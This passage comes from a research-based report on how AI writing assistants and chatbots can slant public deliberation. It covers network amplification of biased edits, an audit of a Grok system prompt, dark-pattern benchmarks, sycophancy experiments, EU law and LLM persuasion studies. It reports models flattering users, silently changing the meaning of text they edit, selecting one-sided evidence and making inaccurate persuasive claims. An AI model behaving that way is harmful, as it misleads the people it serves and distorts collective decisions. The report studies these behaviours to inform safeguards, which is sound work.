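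| Round | Opinion | Shift from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.516 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.546 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 0.055 |
| Eventually | 0.557 | 0.057 |

The final shift is almost three times as large as a single edit. To see why, call the single edit b and the final shift s. Once the group has settled, everyone writes from 0.5 + s. The editor keeps a share m of the shift and adds b, so people read statements at 0.5 + b + ms. They give these a weight of 1 − λ, and since their opinions are no longer changing:

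s = (1 − λ)(b + ms)

Solving for s gives

s = b × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

Here the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.86, and 2.86 × 0.02 ≈ 0.057.

The multiplier exceeds 1 only when λ < m/(1 + m). With m = 0.9, λ has to be below about 0.47, so people must give the rest of the group more weight than their own starting opinion. At λ = 0.6, the group in the example would move by only 0.0125, less than the shift from a single edit. If people had no stubbornness at all, they would all end up at 0.7, the editor's neutral point, however light the editing.

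Tsirtsis and colleagues proved that the formula holds for the average opinion whatever mix of opinions residents start with, as long as everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The direction of the shift depends on where that average starts relative to ν. The same assistant would push a town with a starting average of 0.5 towards the bypass and a town starting at 0.9 away from it.

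### Simulations on real networks

Real networks are less regular than this, so the researchers also ran simulations on networks of Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus users. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and nearly 1.8 million connections. They estimated the editor's effect on each topic from Gemma's actual edits instead of assuming a straight-line formula. They ran each simulation for 100 rounds and varied the share of users who had Gemma edit their posts.

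On abortion, the simulated users started out opposed on average and stayed that way when nobody used the editor. As more of them used it, the average became more favourable, in line with the bias of Gemma's edits. Across topics, the more the edits favoured one side, the further the average ended up in that direction. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the editor favoured the slightly smaller side.

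With 60% of users on the editor, the final shift in the abortion simulations was up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. This figure comes from the most favourable combination of settings that the researchers tried. In the simple formula, a multiplier of 8.9 would require λ, the weight people give their own starting opinion, to be about 0.1 or lower. This is only a rough guide, because the simulated edits didn't follow that formula. Even with a multiplier this large, the final shift may be small if the average effect of a single edit is tiny.

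The connections in these simulations were real, but the opinions and the way people responded to each other were not. The simulations show that a network can amplify an editor's bias if people behave roughly as the Friedkin–Johnsen model describes. They don't show that LinkedIn or any other platform has shifted its users' opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large experiment with real users to find out whether this happens.

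### One line in X's instructions

The editing biases came from the models themselves, but a platform can also introduce bias through its instructions. X's "Explain this post" feature uses Grok to give readers background on a post, and its prompt is public. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and collected 1,170 one-sentence claims. They had GPT-5.4 label each one as for abortion, against it or neutral.

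The labels covered facts that support one side as well as open argument. One example given to GPT-5.4, labelled "for", was a statistic that giving birth is about 14 times as deadly as having an abortion. The audit could therefore detect slant in the choice of facts as well as in the wording.

When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. Most of its claims about pro-life posts were supportive, and 4% were opposed. After accounting for repeated answers to the same post, Grok supported pro-life posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

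The prompt has four guidelines on what makes a good response, and the researchers removed them one at a time. Three had no significant effect on the gap in support. The other is "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who objects.) Including this line added about 20 points to the gap, and without it the gap was not statistically significant.

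That line doesn't mention abortion and even includes a call for objectivity. Someone checking the prompt for bias might have found the line odd, but could hardly have predicted which side it would help. Publishing system prompts, as xAI promised to do after the South Africa episode, is therefore useful mainly because it lets outsiders run this kind of test. A town could test its own assistant the same way, by deleting one instruction at a time and comparing the answers.

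The audit used only 78 posts, all from 2016 and on a single topic, and relied on one model's labels. With so few posts, a smaller bias from the other instructions could have gone undetected. The audit also didn't measure whether Grok's explanations changed anyone's mind.

### What changes in a moderated deliberation

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of deliberations on a platform built at Stanford. They were very different from a social network, which can run for years with no moderator. Participants received balanced briefings beforehand, met in rooms of about 5 to 12 people and questioned a panel of experts. In the rooms, an automated moderator gave each speaker up to 45 seconds at a time. Nobody attended more than four sessions of small-group discussion.

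The time limit matters because amplification takes many rounds. In the bypass example, the distance to the final opinion shrinks by 28% per round, so after four rounds the shift is about 0.042 out of an eventual 0.057. With less stubborn people, the final shift is larger but takes longer to arrive. In the formula, each round adds at most the shift from one edit, so a ninefold amplification needs at least nine rounds in which everyone writes, has their text edited and reads the results. Polis falls far short of this because participants can't reply to each other and most never write a statement. A slanted edit there can still influence votes, but this cycle has little chance to repeat.

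The model also assumes that everything people hear from others has been through the editor. In a spoken discussion, an assistant can't rewrite what people say, though it might summarise one session for the next. A balanced briefing also gives participants another source of information. Suppose the residents in the example give 30% of their weight to a briefing at 0.5, 20% to their own starting opinion and the remaining 50% to each other. The final shift falls from 0.057 to about 0.018, the same as if λ had risen from 0.2 to 0.5. This protection disappears if the same language model writes the briefing.

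People in a well-run deliberation may also be harder to sway than amplification requires. If everyone in a room hears the same average and has the same λ, the formula implies that the spread of opinions shrinks to λ times its original size. Amplification with m = 0.9 needs λ below 0.47, so the spread would have to fall by more than half. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (*Deliberative Distortions?*) looked for this kind of convergence in 21 Deliberative Polls, which combine balanced briefings with moderated small groups. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, they found only a faint tendency for opinions to converge. New information may have hidden part of the effect by driving some people apart, but λ in these groups seems to have been higher than 0.2.

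Averaging may be the wrong description of how opinions change in deliberation. In the simple averaging model, where everyone is equally stubborn, people move closer together but keep their order, so the strongest supporter of the bypass at the start is still the strongest at the end. Goyal and colleagues compared participants in two of the Stanford events with people who only filled in the surveys. Participants changed places more on 97% of the questions in one event and 93% in the other. In a third event, opinions moved more closely in line with the support expressed in a room when speakers gave better reasons, but raising new points had no comparable effect. This evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with people responding to arguments rather than drifting towards an average.

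A single slanted edit might do more in a deliberation than the formula allows, even if the network has no time to amplify it, because models are good at making a statement sound well argued. Röttger and colleagues showed nearly 8,000 people paragraphs from their earlier study and measured how far each reader's opinion moved. Paragraphs written with a model's help moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points where the model had distorted the writer most, and there was no significant difference where it had distorted the writer least.

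The effect of slanted edits on group opinion is easier to measure on a deliberation platform than on a social network. An operator could randomly assign some rooms to read edited statements and others to read the originals, then compare how far opinions moved.

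## Dark patterns in assistants and the laws against them

A dark pattern is a design that gets users to do or believe something against their intention or interest. The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found at least one dark pattern in 95% of popular mobile apps. It also describes an experiment in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled how likely people were to sign up for a dubious service. Aggressive versions provoked a backlash, but people often didn't notice the subtle ones.

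A dark pattern on a website is usually a fixed part of the page that anyone can photograph. A language model can produce one mid-conversation and tailor it to the user, as Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Watchdog*. It may also do this without anyone planning it, because training that rewards popular replies can teach a model to flatter. Shi and colleagues therefore count a model's manipulative or deceptive behaviour as a dark pattern whether or not anyone intended it.

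### Dark patterns, bias and persuasion

Bias is a slant in a text's content, and persuasion is an argument that readers can see and weigh. A dark pattern influences people by other means, such as a default setting, a misleading layout or flattery. The three can overlap, as they do in some features that a town might add to its discussion of the bypass.

Suppose the comment box opens with a draft: "I support the bypass because it will take lorries out of the centre." A resident who is busy or unsure can post it with one click, while an opponent has to delete it first. This is a dark pattern, much like the pre-ticked box. It would still be a dark pattern if a random half of residents got a draft against the bypass, even though the drafts would then favour neither side overall.

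An assistant isn't a dark pattern if it writes a draft only when a resident asks and works from the resident's own notes, though the draft's wording may still be biased. Enríquez and colleagues recommend making such help optional and offering several versions, because people tend to anchor on a single suggestion. The versions would have to differ in substance, since three drafts that all favour the bypass are little better than one.

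Suppose the assistant's summary of the possible routes begins with the one the council prefers. Some route has to come first, so the order alone proves little. If the summary says "The council recommends this route" and gives reasons, that is persuasion, and residents can discount it. The order is a dark pattern if the council told the model to put its route first and the page presents the order as neutral. If residents see the same page but the model put that route first because of its training, the summary has a hidden bias, and it might also be a dark pattern by Shi and colleagues' definition.

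Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. If a resident has the accident figures wrong and the assistant calls this an excellent point, the resident may leave more certain of the mistake. A reply such as "Thanks, that's clear" is ordinary politeness. An assistant that praises every opinion favours neither side, so a test for slant would miss it. Such praise also differs from persuasion because it offers no argument.

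### How often models produce dark patterns

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how readily models produce six kinds of dark pattern. They wrote prompts meant to provoke each kind and had language models generate more, 660 in all. Fourteen models answered every prompt once, giving 9,240 answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o then judged whether each answer contained the targeted pattern.

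| Category | Example | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | 79% |
| User retention | Offering to be a friend who is always there to talk | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Writing a story that someone could use as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Writing as if the chatbot were a person with feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | A Meta model ranking Meta's own Llama above its rivals | 29% |
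| Sycophancy | Reinforcing climate scepticism for someone who mentions reading sceptical articles | 13% |

Across all six categories, the four Claude models had dark-pattern rates between 30% and 36%, and the other ten models had rates between 48% and 61%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest rates. These figures don't measure everyday use, because the prompts were written to provoke the behaviour. The judges were also models, and Gemini rated brand bias in its own family more leniently than the other two did.

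The overall rates are a poor guide to the risks on a deliberation platform. Kran and colleagues derived their categories mainly from the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, and brand bias and user retention are largely commercial problems. A town gains little by keeping a resident chatting, though a vendor that advertises its participation figures might benefit. Sneaking matters much more, because platforms use models to edit and summarise what people write. Sycophancy matters because it can affect people while they are forming their opinions. Anthropomorphization would matter if an assistant wrote "as a parent, I worry about the lorries", because it would be posing as a neighbour. Harmful generation matters mainly if participants use the assistant to produce false or abusive contributions.

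Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate of dark patterns, 30%, but its sneaking rate was 84%. GPT-4o had the lowest sneaking rate, 52%, and an overall rate of 55%. A town that chose between the two by overall rate would pick Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is the worse choice for an editing assistant because of its higher sneaking rate.

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) extended the test to nearly 40 mostly newer models, using 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. It added categories such as substantive evasion, which means dodging a difficult or controversial question instead of answering it or admitting a limit. The table gives some of the English results.

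| Model | All categories | Sneaking | Sycophancy | Substantive evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking mode) | 12% | 38% | 0% | 36% |
| o3 | 19% | 36% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 35% | 2% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 39% | 6% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 30% | 71% | 5% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37% | 43% | 26% | 30% |

The average rate across all the models was 29%, compared with 48% in DarkBench, but the prompts, categories and judges had all changed, so the difference doesn't show that models improved. GPT-4o was included in both tests, and its rate fell from 55% to 20%, probably more because the tests differed than because the model changed.

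Comparisons within DarkBench+ are safer. Claude Opus 4 again did best overall, but it evaded questions about twice as often as o3 or GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V3 was sycophantic in 26% of its answers in English but 8% in Chinese. Neither benchmark covers models released in 2026, so an operator choosing one of those models would have to run the prompts itself.

### What people recognise as manipulation

Benchmarks that use models as judges can't measure what participants would notice. To study this, Shi and colleagues sorted 482 reported incidents involving chatbots into eleven kinds of dark pattern. One of these, which DarkBench lacks, is ideological steering, where a model consistently favours a political view and rarely discloses it. They then showed 34 people a pair of replies for each kind, one with the dark pattern and one without, and interviewed them about the differences.

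People readily noticed when a chatbot broke a strong norm, such as by posing as an authority or prying into private matters. They also tended to notice commercial agendas, obvious bias and agreement without reasons. They often missed politeness, flattery and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Some recognised a pattern but liked it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. People disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user.

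The participants were all between 18 and 29 and used chatbots regularly, so the study can't show how a whole town would react. They could also compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one, which residents using an assistant could not do. Flattery may therefore be even harder to spot in practice. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment on warnings, participants flagged only 4% of sycophantic replies but followed the associated recommendations 77% of the time.

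### Sycophancy and the bias blind spot

Sycophancy is common in some settings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. DarkBench's lower figure of 13% comes from a narrower test, which counted an answer as sycophantic only if it was at least slightly dishonest in order to reinforce the user's views.

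*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on the political effects of sycophancy. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. They discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, a version told to question them or an ordinary version, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

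Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeing chatbots had the opposite effect. Both kinds of chatbot were equally biased, in opposite directions, but people saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Enríquez and colleagues call this a "bias blind spot". On a deliberation platform, people would therefore complain about bias mostly when the assistant contradicted them, and rarely when it misled them by agreeing.

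The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation. The one-sided facts were the main reason people's views became more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Removing validation would therefore not solve the problem if the assistant still chose facts to suit each user.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how a sycophantic assistant can mislead even a perfectly logical person without making any false statements, by selecting evidence that fits what the person already believes. The paper models an assistant that draws its examples from the world as the user imagines it, while the user takes them for a fair sample of the real one.

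Here is how that could work with invented figures. A resident thinks it equally likely that 80% of the town supports the bypass or that the town is evenly split. In fact it is evenly split. The resident mentions that everyone seems to want the bypass and asks for ten typical comments. The assistant picks eight in favour and two against, all of them genuine. If the resident assumes that the comments are a random sample, they are this many times as likely under 80% support as under an even split:

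0.8⁸ × 0.2² / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9

The resident should now be about 87% sure that support is at 80%, since 6.9 / 7.9 ≈ 0.87. Ten more comments chosen the same way would raise this to about 98%. The resident has reasoned correctly, but from a sample the assistant chose to match the original guess.

The paper tested the idea with a puzzle in which people try to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot behaved just like one instructed to give examples that confirmed people's guesses. People did better when they saw random sequences that fitted the rule, because some contradicted what they expected.

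The strongest contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30 tasks, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. People first said which way they were leaning. They then either chatted with a model or went straight to their decision. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet chatting brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of the usual spread of answers in a group, so this is about a fifth of that spread.)

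Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, but people still ended up no further apart than those who hadn't chatted, probably because even a flattering chatbot passes on useful facts and people who expect flattery can partly discount it. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected ordinary AI advice to drive people apart.

Most of these tasks were economic decisions, where people may be less attached to their first answer than on gun control. But the results agree in one important respect with those of Rathje and colleagues, who, as Conlon and Schwardmann note, found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from some of those with special instructions. An ordinary assistant is therefore unlikely to polarise a town merely by being sycophantic. The risk is greater if an operator or provider tells it to please people.

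An operator could end up with a sycophantic assistant by trying to improve its satisfaction scores. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, accuracy was 82% for a version told to put accuracy first, 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic one. But people rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, although with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed small differences.

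The same problem could undermine Stray's standard of equal approval. An assistant might score very well with both sides by giving supporters of the bypass the case for it and opponents the case against it. An operator using the standard should therefore show both sides the same answers, as Stray and colleagues did.

Operators should also test how an assistant responds to argument, since a single neutral question may not reveal sycophancy. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models on 38 contested topics in Brazilian Portuguese. It found two to three times as much sycophancy in debates with a simulated user as in direct questioning. Most models that had seemed to hold a position began to mirror the user once the arguments started. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept their positions, which suggests that this kind of sycophancy depends on how providers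 train their models.

### What EU law forbids and requires

Three EU rules are directly relevant to dark patterns in assistants. One is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, and the other two are in the AI Act. All three applied by December 2026.

| Rule | What it does | Applies from | Small operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair free and informed decisions | 17 February 2024 | Mostly exempt |
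| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Bans manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | 2 February 2025 | Covered |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Requires disclosure of AI in certain conversations and content | 2 August 2026 | Covered |

Article 25 is the closest match to the idea of a dark pattern. It doesn't require significant harm, and the DSA's preamble includes designs that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect". The pre-filled comment supporting the bypass would be an obvious candidate. But the article exempts firms that have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless they run one of the very largest platforms. Many civic technology companies would probably qualify, but a council-owned one might not, because the EU's definition of a small firm generally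 leaves out companies in which public bodies hold 25% or more.

It is less clear whether the DSA applies when a council runs the platform itself. The DSA covers online services normally provided for payment, and a free public consultation may not be one.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to small operators and public authorities, but its threshold is high. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A hidden instruction to favour one bypass route might count as deceptive, but proving that it changed residents' decisions and caused significant harm would be difficult.

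Article 50 mainly requires disclosure. An assistant that talks to residents must let them know that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes text that AI generated or altered, to inform the public on matters of public interest, must also disclose that AI was used. This second duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A council whose clerk checks and signs off a summary therefore doesn't have to tell residents that a model wrote it.

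Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a way computers can detect. (In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply.) The duty doesn't cover standard editing or changes that leave the meaning substantially intact. An edit that reversed a resident's opinion would change the meaning, so the second exception wouldn't apply, but a mark meant for computers wouldn't alert the resident.

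### Do these rules miss subtle slant?

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biases like those they found in edited posts and in X's explanations are "problematic" but legal in the EU. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their testing, but it is unclear whether they have to test for slanted edits. Its stricter rules for the most powerful models concern systemic risks such as illegal, false or discriminatory content at scale, and true but one-sided text is not among them. The Act also treats systems as high-risk only if they are intended to influence elections or referendums. The DSA requires platforms to assess risks to civic discourse only if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a single town's platform would be exempt.

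Most of these rules cover serious wrongs in a particular system or piece of content, so they are hard to apply to slanted editing. A slanted edit may contain nothing false and shift each reader only slightly, and the effect may be visible only across thousands of edits.

A defender of the current law could reply that this analysis concentrates on systemic risk and disclosure and gives too little weight to the bans on manipulation. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but its ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. Article 25 of the DSA can apply even when a text is true and nobody meant to deceive. If a button labelled "improve my writing" regularly turned opposition to the bypass into support, a regulator could plausibly treat it as a deceptive interface. The defender might add that the law should leave milder slants alone, because banning them would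 require a public authority to decide what counts as a neutral political answer.

The reply is persuasive for large platforms and for edits that change what people meant. It is weaker for a slanted answer in a chat window, because the content of an answer may not count as interface design. It also offers little to residents of a town whose platform belongs to a small company, since Article 25 probably doesn't apply to such a platform and the AI Act's ban requires significant harm. The remaining safeguard is disclosure, which may not protect those residents much. The Decoder reported that in Cheng and colleagues' research on personal conflicts, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence on their judgements.

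The concern about an official definition of neutrality is a good reason not to ban slant, but it doesn't rule out requiring tests for it. Without waiting for a new law, a council could write a contract that requires the vendor to publish the system prompt, compare a sample of statements before and after editing, and let outsiders repeat the tests. The council would then have to use its rights under the contract, and Weinberg found that public bodies often fail to do so.

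## How strongly language models persuade in open political conversation

An assistant can also change people's opinions by ordinary argument, without any dark pattern. A resident may ask about the bypass, read the case for it and come to support it. Residents can see the arguments but may not know that the operator instructed the assistant to make them. In experiments, about ten minutes of conversation with a model instructed to persuade typically moves opinion on a policy by around 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

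### How researchers measure persuasion

Participants rate how much they agree with a policy, talk with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rate their agreement again. A randomly chosen control group gives the same ratings but has no persuasive conversation.

Suppose average support for the bypass starts at 50. It rises to 62 among residents who talk with a model arguing for the bypass, and to 52 in a control group who talk with a model about holidays. The effect is 62 − 52 = 10 points. This leaves out the 2-point rise that occurred without any argument, perhaps because people had thought about the question again.

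The 10 points are an average, so every resident may have moved by 10, or one in five may have moved by 50 and the rest not at all. The figure does not mean that 10% of residents changed sides. Some experiments count supporters instead of averaging ratings, and in those, an effect of 10 points means ten more supporters in every hundred people.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD) of people's answers. If residents' ratings of the bypass have an SD of 25 points, an effect of 10 points is 0.4 SD.

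### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their three experiments, run in Britain with a combined sample of 76,977 people, had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

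The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

The experiments varied the models, their training and their instructions to test how each affected persuasion. The table combines these results with the baseline figures that Hackenburg and colleagues added in the *Science* version.

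| Change | Extra effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message by it | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
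| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The most effective method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted shift. This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no significant difference.

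Prompting raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. The researchers compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven specific strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Appealing to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and so did starting by drawing out the person's own views.

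Personalisation had little effect, adding no more than a point to persuasion whichever method was used. In some conversations, the model knew the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. In others, the training or the reward model also drew on details such as age, education and party. Hiding residents' personal details from a town's assistant therefore protects their privacy but is unlikely to make the assistant much less persuasive.

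Size affected persuasiveness less than post-training did, at least among the best models. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same post-training, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points. They found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had post-trained themselves. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, a much larger model from the same company. So an operator can't assume that a small, cheap model is safe.

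### More claims, and more false ones

The more persuasive models and prompts mostly produced more factual claims per conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search check all 466,769 claims for accuracy. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose:

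| Model | Accurate claims, told to use facts | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The researchers also picked the 500 conversations they expected to be the most persuasive, based on the model, its training and its instructions. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. They contained about 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average across all conversations was under six claims, with 16% inaccurate.

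The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model asked for a long list of facts may run out of accurate ones. If so, checking an assistant's facts would make it more truthful without making it much less persuasive.

### Models against campaign advertisements

Opinions about candidates are harder to shift than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which a model argued for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the American experiment had 2,306 participants, and the model had a stronger effect on people who had opposed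 its candidate. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was a couple of points out of 100. This is much smaller than the 9.4 points in the British policy experiments, but Rand called it substantially larger than the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger than in the United States.

Nature Asia (2025) reported that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the models had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. A deliberation platform could therefore give both sides of a debate identical instructions and still provide one side with less accurate arguments. Arguments about policy were more persuasive than arguments about personality. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia noted, so the results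 may not carry over to ordinary political settings.

Rand's comparison with advertisements relied on typical effects from other research. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested models and advertisements in the same experiment. They ran two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. The issues were whether to raise the US minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees. They measured the share of people who supported a policy rather than the average rating. On college fees, conversations with a model raised that share by 20 percentage points, and a short campaign video raised it by 13.5.

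On the minimum wage, the models' effect was about 14 points and the video's about 6. This comparison is weaker because the video failed to load and the researchers adapted a figure from an earlier experiment. Even on college fees, the treatments differed in more than their source, since the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the model typically wrote more than 600 words and people could raise their own objections. The result shows that talking to a model can move people more than watching an advertisement, but not that models make better arguments than campaigns do.

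In the second experiment, the models always argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the average effect and how it changed when the models were told to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in Britain.

| Model | Average effect | Basic instruction | Told to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
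| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The margins of error on these averages are wide, but Claude also came first and Grok last on each issue separately. All of these models date from 2025, and their successors may rank differently. The instruction to use facts helped Claude and Grok but roughly halved GPT-5's effect. GPT-5 had done best with the basic instruction, perhaps because it often urged people to take action, such as contacting their representative. An operator would have to test an instruction on the model it uses to know the instruction's effect, as with the line about "mainstream narratives" in X's prompt.

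In the first experiment, the models followed the instruction to argue for one side in every conversation. In the second, Chen and colleagues mention only one refusal, in which Claude discussed both sides instead. A town therefore can't count on a provider's guardrails to stop an operator from turning a neutral-looking assistant into an advocate.

### Models against expert debaters

If a larger volume of information is more persuasive, models have an advantage over people because they can write several paragraphs in a second. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having people and models argue for the same British policies in text chats. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

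| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Models limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| Models without limits | 13.9 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could talk to the model that had beaten them, see its instructions and look up what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

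Limiting the length and speed of the models' replies worked better. Normally the replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers cut them to about 55 words and delayed them by a minute and a half, similar to a debater's pace, claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models were then no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

A platform could easily adopt a limit like this. Shorter replies would probably make a slanted assistant less persuasive, but the experiment changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered. Residents would also learn less from each reply. The assistant would still have considerable influence, since the restricted models moved people by nearly 10 points.

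Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Those who had heard a larger share of them were hardly any more likely to feel that the other side had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Most of the shift had disappeared by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for elections that are months away, but less so for deliberation platforms, where people may vote a few minutes after talking to the assistant and the tally records their opinion at that moment.

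Campaigns may also find it harder than deliberation platforms to get people to talk with a model at length. The 2025 experiments paid people to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many would have long political conversations with a model in ordinary life. People on a deliberation platform have already come to discuss the question, but they may hear from neighbours who disagree with the assistant, which nobody in these experiments did.

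### From opinions to actions

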